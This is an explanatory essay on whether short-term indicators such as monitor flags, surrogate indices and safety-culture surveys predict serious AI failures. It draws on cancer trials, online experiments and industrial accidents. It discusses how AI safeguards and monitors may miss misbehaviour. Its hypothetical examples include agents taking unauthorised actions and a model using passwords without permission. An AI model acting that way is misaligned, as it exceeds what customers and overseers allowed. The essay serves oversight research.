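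*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates VanderWeele's analysis as three questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. Could the treatment do harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate? Could a common cause explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment improve the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others? Answering these questions takes judgement, but an AI company could ask them before a release, when it has no outcome data.

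### How medicine tests a surrogate

Researchers who have data from many randomised trials can test a surrogate more directly. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then plot each trial as a point on a graph and fit a line through the points. R² is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the line accounts for. If R² is close to 1, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome well.

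*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this trial-level association from the association among individual patients. Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes, they have had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women who had a complete response later suffered events such as recurrence or death at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so knowing how much a treatment raised the share of complete responses barely helped predict how much it would reduce those later events.

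A common cause can produce this pattern. Women with less aggressive tumours may be more likely both to have a complete response and to live longer, whichever drug they take. The result also comes from only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer.

Other surrogates have done much better, and one has done well in some trials and badly in others.

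| Cancer and treatment | Surrogate | Outcome | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | Complete response | Survival without recurrence or similar events | 0.03 |
| HER2-positive breast, drugs after surgery | Survival without recurrence | Survival | 0.85 |
| Advanced colorectal, 10 earlier trials | Survival without progression | Survival | 0.98 |
| Advanced colorectal, 22 trials in a later analysis | Survival without progression | Survival | 0.46 |
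| Prostate, radiotherapy | Time to biochemical recurrence | Survival | 0.16 |
| Prostate, radiotherapy | Survival without biochemical recurrence | Survival | 0.56 |

The prostate figures come from *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* (2023), and the rest come from Buyse and colleagues. Biochemical recurrence is a rise in a blood marker after treatment. The last surrogate in the table counts deaths as well as recurrences, so it partly measures the outcome it is meant to predict. This may be why its R² is so much higher than for recurrence alone. Including serious failures in an AI safety index would inflate its R² in the same way, making the index's other components look more useful than they are.

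The colorectal figures show that a surrogate can lose its value. Buyse and colleagues say that when the first trials were run, patients whose cancer had progressed had few other treatments. Later patients had more, so what happened after progression had a greater effect on how long they lived. This is the transportability problem again, caused here by improvements in medicine.

Doctors' reactions to a surrogate can also weaken its relation to the outcome. Women who don't have a complete response may get more aggressive treatment after surgery, and if that treatment works, a drug that produces fewer complete responses can end up with the same survival as one that produces more. Similarly, if an AI company's staff restrict any model with a high flag rate, a model that misbehaves twice as often may cause as few serious failures as the others. The trial-level association would then be weak even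 though the flags gave useful warning.

Researchers disagree about how high R² should be. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a lung cancer analysis, calls anything above 0.5 good. *Correlation between surrogate endpoints and overall survival in unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma patients* follows reporting guidelines that call 0.5 to 0.69 moderate and 0.7 or more strong. The prostate surrogate with an R² of 0.56 would be good on the first scale and moderate on the second, and it did not meet the threshold its own researchers had set. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the cut-offs published by German regulators as arbitrary.

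The surrogate threshold effect is often more useful for a decision. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some benefit in the outcome, after allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose an AI developer has tested 20 changes on randomly chosen customers and compared those customers with the rest. On average, the percentage fall in serious incidents was 0.8 times the percentage fall in flags, and a prediction for a new change has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

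| Fall in flags | Predicted change in serious incidents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% fewer | 41% fewer to 9% more |
| 31% | 25% fewer | 50% fewer to no change |
| 50% | 40% fewer | 65% fewer to 15% fewer |

The threshold is a fall of about 31% in flags. A change that cuts flags by 20% might help, but the developer couldn't rule out harm.

The patch in the earlier example cut flags by two thirds, far above this threshold, but incidents still rose by 20%. The calculation assumes that a new change works much as earlier ones did. Buyse and colleagues similarly warn that even a well-tested surrogate may fail for drugs with a new mechanism of action.

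Many surrogates in use have not passed a trial-level test. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* concludes that the strength of the surrogates used in cancer medicine is often unknown or weak. According to Buyse and colleagues, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates for survival in most advanced solid tumours assessed with pooled patient data. The successes include recurrence-free survival after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma.

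AI developers are much further from running such a test. They would need many randomised releases, each with enough serious failures to estimate an effect, and a single release will usually have none. They could start with a more common harm, such as unauthorised actions that cost a customer money, and test whether changes that reduce flags also reduce those losses. Online platforms run many randomised experiments and have already developed methods for combining them. Even if the changes did reduce losses, developers would not know whether the same relation holds for the rarest and worst failures.

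### Why people use imperfect surrogates

Waiting for the true outcome can also delay an effective treatment by years. In Buyse and colleagues' analysis of patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about 6 years for 20% to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that uses survival without recurrence could therefore report in about half the time.

A rule against surrogates would also affect which treatments researchers study. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal cite evidence that slow outcomes lead scientists to favour cancer drugs they can evaluate quickly. An AI company that accepted only long-run evidence might likewise fix faults that appear within weeks and neglect precautions whose benefits take years to show.

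Whether to act on a surrogate depends on the size of the possible mistake as well as its probability. Suppose a company thinks a new safeguard has an 80% chance of preventing four serious failures a year and a 20% chance of adding two. The expected result is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2, or 2.8 fewer failures a year, so waiting two years for better evidence would mean 5.6 more failures on average. If the bad case would add 20 failures a year instead of two, the expected result is 0.8 more failures a year, and the company should wait or test the safeguard on a small scale. Engineers can't learn much about how bad the bad case could be from a correlation between flags and past failures, so they also have to consider what else the safeguard changes.

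The US Food and Drug Administration grants some breast cancer drugs accelerated approval based on complete response, but still requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous, since nobody has shown across trials that a treatment's effect on complete response predicts its effect on long-term outcomes, but they find it clinically tenable. Once flags fall under a new safeguard, an AI company could similarly give it to a random half of its customers, keep the old one for the rest, and count serious incidents in both groups for a year. It would have to decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the safeguard. If failures are very rare, a year may be too short to reveal harm, so the company would also need staged tests of whether its staff can still detect and stop the failures that remain.

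## Estimating long-run effects with a surrogate index

A company that gives a new safeguard to a random half of its customers can see within a month how the flags change, but it must wait a year to see the effect on annual serious incidents. Economists and online platforms often deal with this kind of delay by using a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict the long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and its assumptions. Earlier versions of the paper circulated for years, and several platforms have already compared such predictions with later outcomes.

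### The calculation

The method combines two datasets. The first comes from a short experiment and records who was treated, each participant's background traits and the short-term results. The second contains older data on the same traits and short-term results, plus the long-run outcome. It doesn't have to include who received any treatment.

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-term measures and background traits.
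2. Use the model to predict the outcome of every participant in the experiment, treated or not.
3. Average the predictions within each group.
4. Subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

With S for the short-term measures, X for the traits and Y for the long-run outcome, the surrogate index is:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated from the older records

Suppose an AI company's records show that a customer has, on average, 0.10 costly incidents over 12 months, plus 0.02 for each flag and 0.05 for each blocked action in the first month. The company then tries a safeguard for a month.

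| Average per customer | With safeguard | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the first month | 6 | 10 |
| Blocked actions in the first month | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted incidents in 12 months | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The estimated effect is 0.13 fewer incidents per customer per year, and the company has it eleven months early.

For the estimate to be right, the experiment has to be valid, which random assignment normally ensures. The measures and traits together must also meet Prentice's criterion, which means that customers with the same flags, blocked actions and traits must have the same expected number of incidents with or without the safeguard. Athey and colleagues add an assumption they call comparability, which earlier work had left unstated. It is a form of transportability, and it requires a customer with given measures and traits to have the same expected outcome in the older records as in the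 experiment.

The data can't confirm these assumptions, because no customer's treatment and long-run outcome appear in the same data set. Athey and colleagues show how much a violation could matter. If the safeguard changes a customer's yearly incidents by at most 0.05 through paths that the measures miss, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect is between 0.08 and 0.18 fewer incidents, before sampling error. The company has to justify the 0.05 limit from what it knows about the safeguard. If it can't set any limit, and the outcome can take any value, positive or negative, such as a customer's profit, the data are compatible with an effect of any size. A count of incidents can't fall below zero, which still limits the possible effect, though perhaps only loosely.

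### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, 4,405 people could join the programme and 1,040 could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, the team tried to estimate the nine-year effect by applying an index learned from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to Riverside's early data.

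| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, so it raised employment quickly, but the effect then shrank. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index came close to the actual nine-year effect because it drew on records from the other sites, which showed how early employment usually related to later employment. The team calculated that the index's standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate made after waiting the full nine years.

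Six quarters of data were enough, but three missed a large effect of the programme, which the team found when they used the real outcomes to test Prentice's criterion. They could discover this only because they had nine years of results. The test conditions also favoured the method somewhat. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the outcome, and the other sites had run trials of the same programme, so the older records included people who had been through something similar. An AI company with an unfamiliar safeguard would not have such records.

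Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a "library" of indices, each listing the smallest set of measures that has matched long-run results across several studies. If six quarters of data matched the long-run results of many job-training programmes, for instance, researchers would have good reason to trust six quarters of data for the next one.

### The record at Netflix and *The Boston Globe*

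In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method on 1,098 treatment groups from randomised tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a daily outcome to predict its 63-day average, then compared the predicted effects with those measured over 63 days.

The team reports that the two approaches led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Most changes had no detectable effect, so even a rule that declared every change ineffective would have agreed with the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The 95% also looks slightly too high. About 21% of the groups had a significant effect at 63 days but only 13.5% had a significant effect on the index, so the two approaches must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.

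The figures for launch decisions are more informative. The index had a recall of 65%, so it picked out 65 of every 100 changes with a significant benefit at 63 days. Its precision was 79%, so Netflix would have launched those 65 along with about 17 others whose benefit was not significant at 63 days. None of the launches would have been significantly harmful.

Missed improvements are a small problem for Netflix, because shorter tests let it run more tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed improvements, if extra tests cost little and their gains are additive. An AI company would care more about harmful launches, and the evidence on those is thinner. The index gave a significant result for about 148 groups, and some of the results were negative. Even if all 148 had been launches, the true rate of harmful launches could still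 be about 2%, by the rule of three.

*The Boston Globe* used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers should receive a discount. In August 2018, it cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them by lottery, with better odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) predicted later revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and used this index to work out who should get a discount.

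After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could compare this rule with one learned from actual 18-month revenue. The index-based rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules assigned the same treatment to 72% of subscribers. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than offering no discounts. Neither did an index with only one month of data, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price. The researchers project a gain of $4–5 million over three years, but this figure comes from the index's own predictions, so it is not further evidence that the method works.

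They also point out that a good decision doesn't require an accurate forecast. A targeting rule loses money only where the index ranks the wrong option first. Similarly, if an AI company predicts that a free safeguard will prevent 13 incidents and it prevents only 5, the company was still right to adopt it. The size of the error matters when the safeguard is expensive or the company has to choose between it and another one.

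### Early gains that reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change's short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Experimenters at Microsoft, for example, looked for experiments in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. Participants thought that published examples exaggerate the problem, because reversals are more interesting to write about. But teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so long-run data are missing for many of the extreme cases.

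Most known reversals are in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games and content quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of the safeguards that usually demote low-quality material such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than users with the usual safeguards. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

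AI safeguards may have more in common with these cases than with a typical Netflix test. When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, the customer loses time immediately, but the benefit is avoiding an incident that would have happened months later. A company that judged safeguards by a month of customer activity could easily remove the useful ones.

Participants also found that an elaborate index often does little better than an autosurrogate, the short-run version of the outcome. To forecast activity over six months, for instance, a platform might use activity in the first week. Managers find an autosurrogate easier to understand and therefore to trust. It works less well when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, such as a travel booking, or when the product changes radically. Both exceptions apply to serious AI failures, because the first month's count will nearly always be zero and a new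 model may be a radical change.

Sigerson and colleagues warn that an estimate from a surrogate index can look more precise than it is. The calculation replaces each person's outcome with a prediction, and predictions vary less than real outcomes. If the short-term measures account for 10% of the variance in the outcome, the predictions have about a third of its standard deviation (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). With plenty of older records, the confidence interval shrinks in proportion. The interval covers sampling error, but not error from a hidden common cause of the short-term measures and the outcome, or from a change in the relation between them.

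Long experiments can expose such errors, and the participants agreed that nobody can validate an index without at least a few of them. In a 21-month experiment on the amount of advertising at Pandora, a music service, researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from non-experimental data. Many of those estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign. Participants generally thought that an index works only for the class of experiment that produced it. An index built from experiments on notifications could badly mislead a team that changes how posts are ranked. An index may also fail once teams start optimizing for the short-term measures.

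### Repairs for hidden causes, noise and lasting treatments

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) tries to correct for a hidden common cause of the short-term measures and the outcome by using two indirect signs of it. In the example of the AI company, customers with complicated systems have both more flags and more failures, but the company may have no direct measure of complexity.

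One sign of complexity might be the number of programs a customer ran before the experiment. This number may be directly related to failures, but it may be linked to the safeguard, the flags and the other sign only through complexity and known traits. The other sign might be how long the customer took to set up its account. Among customers with the same complexity, flags and traits, set-up time must not help predict later failures. The company then looks for a prediction formula that includes the number of programs and whose errors average zero at every set-up time. If set-up time carries enough information about complexity, the errors also average zero at every level of complexity, and complexity no longer distorts the forecast.

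Hung and Chen tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The randomised trial found that the programme raised fourth-year earnings by $15.30 a week. A standard index based on the second and third years estimated a gain of $7.05, and the corrected index estimated $16.43. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the corrected estimate has a 95% interval of roughly $1 to $32, and the trial's interval, about $5 to $26, includes the standard index's estimate. The correction still assumes that the treatment has no effect outside the short-term measures and that the relations hold in both data sets. The relations did hold here because Hung and Chen made the two data sets by randomly splitting one trial.

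Noise is a separate problem. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that the treatment acts through a few hidden states, such as how cautious an agent is, and that each metric measures them with random error. The regression then gives the metrics too little weight, and the forecast effect is too small. In the simplest case, with one hidden state and k equally noisy metrics, the estimate recovers this share of the true effect:

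share recovered = k × V / (k × V + N)

V is the variance of the hidden state and N is the variance of the noise in each metric. If N is three times V, one metric recovers 25% of the effect, three recover 50%, ten recover 77% and thirty recover 91%. With many overlapping metrics, ordinary regression produces unstable weights, so Lal and colleagues recommend methods such as ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. Adding metrics helps this much only if their errors are independent. Thirty metrics from one monitor may all miss the same misbehaviour, in which case a thirty-first from that monitor would not help. The method also assumes that the whole effect passes through the hidden states and that all the relationships are linear.

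The standard surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course or a temporary discount. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to treatments that continue after the experiment, as a permanent safeguard would. The extended method predicts the next period's measures from the current ones and the continuing treatment, and repeats this until the date of interest. In two experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, each with over a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods. The method assumes that each period's measures capture all the later effects of earlier treatment. Errors can also build up, since each prediction depends on the one before.

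*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) treats each past experiment as a single data point, much as cancer researchers do in trial-level analysis. It uses 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days. The formula comes from the past experiments whose early effects most resembled the new one's. With this method, Prentice's criterion doesn't have to hold for individual users, but the new experiment has to belong to the same population of experiments as the old ones. The method also needs at least as many past experiments as the formula has short-term measures, and usually far more.

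Chance can make such an analysis look better than it is. If a treated group happens to contain unusually active users, its early and late results will both be high even when the treatment does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to correct for this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in half, then estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

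### What an AI developer would need

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar forecasting problem, but the outcome they consider is how many people use a product after six months. Safety would be harder to forecast, partly because safety failures are rare.

Suppose a safeguard halves serious incidents. A trial with two equal groups needs about 70 incidents, roughly 47 without the safeguard and 23 with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that normally has five serious incidents a year would need almost twenty years. Learning an index from 20 such trials would take about 1,400 incidents, so the developer would have to choose a more common outcome, such as any unauthorised action that changes or exposes a customer's data.

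The past interventions also have to be comparable. Tighter permissions, a stronger sandbox and a new training method prevent incidents in different ways, so a developer with 20 past experiments may have only a few of each kind. Several developers could pool their results in a library like the one Athey and colleagues propose, provided they defined incidents the same way and tracked them for the same length of time.

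The relation between early measures and later incidents must also hold when the model changes. If the outcome takes 12 months to measure, the newest complete records describe models from at least a year ago, which could easily be several versions out of date. If a more capable model makes every kind of flagged behaviour equally more dangerous, the index gets the size of an effect wrong but its sign right. The index can get the sign wrong too if only some kinds become more dangerous, as in this invented example.

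| Flagged behaviour | Change in flags a year | Incidents per flag, old model | Predicted change in incidents | Incidents per flag, new model | Actual change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletions | −1,000 | 1 in 100 | −10 | 1 in 100 | −10 |
| Use of passwords without permission | +500 | 1 in 1,000 | +0.5 | 1 in 20 | +25 |
| Total | −500 | | −9.5 | | +15 |

The old model was seldom able to do harm with a password, so the index estimated from its records gave password use almost no weight. The new model is better at using passwords, and a safeguard expected to prevent about ten incidents a year instead adds fifteen.

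A developer can check for this problem using its past models. It could fit an index to data from one model's customers, use the next model's first month to forecast that model's incidents over 12 months, and compare the forecast with the actual count. Small errors across several generations would be decent evidence that the index will work for the next model, but much weaker evidence if that model can do something none of its predecessors could.

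### Partial versions

Even without the data for a full index, a developer can introduce a safeguard to its workloads in random order (a stepped-wedge design) and track the results. Suppose it has 40 workloads, such as internal coding or a particular customer's accounts, and its engineers can't equip them all at once. It could randomly assign ten to get the safeguard immediately, ten after four months, ten after eight and the last ten after a year.

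Throughout the first year, the developer can compare workloads that have the safeguard with those still waiting for it. If it updates the model in month five, the update reaches both groups, so the developer won't mistake its effect for the safeguard's. Without a lottery, managers would probably start with the riskiest workloads. Those would still have more incidents than the rest, so the safeguard could look useless or even harmful.

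Adding the safeguard to workloads in a random order has little downside when the engineers could not have worked faster anyway. If they could have, the delay exposes the last workloads to avoidable harm. The developer should then protect the most dangerous workloads first and randomise only the others, although the results will not show how well the safeguard works on the most dangerous ones.

The outcome could be the number of serious incidents within 12 months. Only the first and last groups can be compared over the full year, while the middle groups add shorter comparisons. The developer should define "serious" in advance and ask reviewers to classify incidents without knowing which workloads had the safeguard. It should also wait a few months before the final count, since some incidents are discovered late. Forty workloads may have too few serious incidents for a clear answer, so it would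 make sense to count a more common harm as well.

The rollout can also test an index. The developer records each workload's flags, blocked actions and minor incidents during the first month after the draw, along with the index's prediction. A year later, it checks the prediction against the difference between the first and last groups, and against a simpler forecast based on minor incidents alone. It can test several safeguards on the same workloads if it draws a separate random order for each and the safeguards don't interfere with one another. With four rollouts a year, the developer would have a dozen completed tests after about four years. A dozen tests could show that an index is badly wrong, but would be too few to fit a formula with many measures.

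## Whether safety indicators reveal an organisation's safety culture

A company's board can learn from a staged rollout whether a safeguard prevents incidents, but not whether managers would keep the safeguard if it delayed a launch by a month. Whether they would depends on the company's safety culture, which other industries have tried to measure for decades. Some of their researchers have checked the measurements against later accidents.

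Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) recount in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* that the term "safety culture" entered the nuclear industry through the international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They cite the psychologist Edgar Schein, who defined an organisation's culture as the basic assumptions a group has learned from solving its problems and teaches to new members. People rarely state such assumptions, so assessors have to infer them.

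### Surveys, interviews, observation and traces

Assessors usually study safety culture with a safety climate survey, which asks employees how much they agree with statements about their workplace. Assessors can also interview staff, watch them work, or check ordinary records for signs of the culture, such as overdue repairs.

| Method | Possible use at an AI developer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
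| Climate survey | Staff rate the statement "My manager would delay a launch over a safety concern" | Staff who fear being identified may give safe answers |
| Interviews | An outsider asks engineers what happened the last time somebody raised a concern | A few people choose what to tell, and the interviewer chooses what to ask |
| Observation | An outsider sits in on launch reviews | People may take more care while somebody watches, and no hard decision may come up |
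| Behavioural traces | An auditor checks how long known monitoring faults stay unrepaired | A backlog may come from too few staff, or from better fault-finding |

Some survey questions barely distinguish one plant from another because almost everyone agrees with them. American nuclear workers, for example, gave an average score of 6.54 out of 7 to statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Other questions measure how dangerous the job is instead of the safety climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), had experts examine 29 climate questionnaires and found such questions in some of them. Roofers will report more danger and have more injuries than office workers even if their employer is just as careful, so these questions make climate look more closely related to injuries than it is.

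Surveys can still reveal problems. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, oversees safety culture at power plants, but many of its own employees have said in surveys that they fear reprisals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017).

Traces have the advantage of not relying on anyone to describe the culture. When NRC inspectors find a fault at a plant, they can label it with a wider cause. If a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may attribute this to the way the plant controls its work. The NRC can declare a wider problem if four findings within a year have the same label and it also doubts the plant's efforts to fix the problem. At an AI developer, an auditor might look at how long alerts wait for human review. METR reportedly found such reviews running days behind at Anthropic. The auditor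 would still have to ask why, because the delay could mean that managers gave the work low priority or that the number of alerts had grown faster than the company could hire reviewers.

### Whether a good climate predicts fewer accidents

*Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, combined studies of what makes workers safe, from their personalities to their managers. It found that the work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries of all these factors, with an average correlation of −0.39 across six studies after correcting for unreliable measurement.

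A correlation of −0.39 means that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two workplaces picked at random, the one with the better climate will have the lower accident rate about 63% of the time. This is better than chance, but a board couldn't rely on it to judge a single company.

Many studies of safety climate and injuries asked workers about the climate after the injuries had happened. Beus and colleagues therefore separated the studies that measured climate first from those that measured injuries first.

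| Earlier measure | Later measure | Studies | Combined sample | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate of a group or organisation | Injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Injuries | Climate of a group or organisation | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
| Injuries | One employee's view of the climate | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

Safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with past injuries (−0.29) than with later ones (−0.24). Injuries may therefore shape the climate more than the climate shapes injuries, because workers learn something from an accident about how seriously their employer takes safety. But the difference is small, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the reverse, with −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for past ones, although it mixed individual and group results.

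A board has to allow for the effect of injuries on safety climate, even if the effect of climate on injuries is equally strong. Suppose an AI company goes a year without a serious incident, mostly by luck. Its staff then rate the safety climate highly in a survey, partly because nothing went wrong. If the board treats the survey as independent confirmation of the clean record, it will count the same luck twice as evidence of safety.

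Beus and colleagues also found that the longer a study counted injuries after the survey, the less well the survey predicted them. The length of this period accounted for 39% of the variation among the 11 results. New managers or new equipment may have changed the climate during that time. The studies counted injuries for only about nine months on average, so they offer little support for a five-year forecast at a company that replaces its main product several times a year.

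The part of safety climate that best predicted later injuries was how strongly workers thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten studies. It was also the only part for which the analysis indicated a negative relation across settings. For climate as a whole, the estimated range of correlations was −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries.

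### A survey of American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues had unusually good data for testing whether culture relates to the safety of a whole plant. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites (97% of those operating in the United States) answered a survey about safety culture. They were 48% of those invited, who were chosen at random, about 100 from each site. The team compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

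| Performance measure | Correlation with survey, 2010 | Correlation with survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations sent to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings labelled with a wider cause | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
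| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better safety culture scores generally did better on these measures. Six of the 11 correlations were statistically significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, whereas chance alone would produce about one across all 22. Morrow and colleagues describe the relations as stronger and more consistent in 2010, the year culture was measured. Their regressions, which use nine separate aspects of culture, fit that description. But the overall score correlated about as strongly with the measures in both years, averaging −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

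Each figure is imprecise because the sample has 63 sites. The 2011 correlation with unplanned shutdowns, −0.27, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to −0.49. The survey took place in mid-2010, so some of that year's shutdowns had already happened and may have affected the answers.

The 2011 results avoid that problem, but they don't show whether the survey adds information beyond a plant's past record. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 may well have many in 2011, and its managers already know about the earlier ones. To show that the survey adds information, the researchers would have to compare sites with the same 2010 record but different survey scores, and they did not report such a comparison. They also caution that a single survey can't establish that culture causes performance.

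The closest link was between allegations and what the survey called a questioning attitude, meaning that staff promptly notice and report conditions that could affect safety. Sites that scored lower on it tended to have more allegations in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that people who turn to the regulator may have lost confidence that their own plant will deal with a problem.

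The worker accident rate was the only one of the 11 measures that had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. Yet it is one of the numbers companies most often use to show that they are safe.

### Texas City and Davis-Besse

BP's managers relied on that kind of number at their Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

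The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that a low rate of personal injuries had given BP a false picture of its process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. An independent panel chaired by James Baker reached a similar conclusion about BP's American refineries. Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as handrails and protective boots, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

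Other records did show the danger. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in the years before the explosion, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most earlier start-ups. A count of those start-ups would have been a much better indicator than the injury rate. Surveys and audits had also found serious safety problems at the refinery, so BP had evidence about its culture. The board's investigators criticised managers for doing too little in response.

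The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own performance indicators were misleading at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. Until then, the indicators had rated the plant green, the best colour. One of them tracked coolant leaks, but the leak was well below the legal limit, so the rating stayed green.

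The NRC's lessons-learned task force found that both the plant and the regulator had missed or failed to follow up warning signs. Boric acid was clogging the filters of radiation monitors, which staff had to replace far more often than usual, and it kept coating the air coolers. The plant had left deposits on the vessel lid after earlier shutdowns and had repeatedly put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. An inspector could have seen from a chart of filter changes that something was wrong, but would have learned more about the culture from how long the modification had been postponed, because the delay showed what managers did when safety work competed with running the plant.

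At both Texas City and Davis-Besse, the useful indicators concerned the equipment that later failed. For an AI developer, similar indicators might be the number of runs that began with a monitor switched off, how long known gaps in a sandbox stayed open, and how often managers extended the deadline for closing them. A falling rate of made-up facts in chatbot replies would be as poor a guide to containment as BP's injury rate was to the condition of its tower. Investigators identified the useful records at both sites with hindsight, so a developer would still have to test whether these indicators predict failures.

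### When more reports are good news

Indicators that depend on people to report problems can look worse where the safety culture is better. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting to find fewer in units with better leadership and working relationships. Instead, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

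Edmondson brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed staff in the eight units without knowing her results or hypotheses. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses considered it normal to document errors and weren't afraid to tell their manager about them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes other units as authoritarian and punitive, and quotes a nurse who had made a mistake in one of them: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

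Edmondson concluded that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Willingness acts like the recall of an AI monitor:

reported errors = actual errors × share reported

If one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, its manager sees 16. If another makes 40 and reports 5%, its manager sees only 2, so the second unit looks eight times safer even though it makes twice as many errors.

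Eight units are a small sample, and other things affect error rates too. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang and Mark, 2011) studied 279 nursing units in 146 American hospitals and found that a unit's learning climate correlated with its medication error rate, but also appeared to interact with the number of nurses. A high count of reports therefore doesn't prove that a unit has a good culture, because the unit may be making more mistakes.

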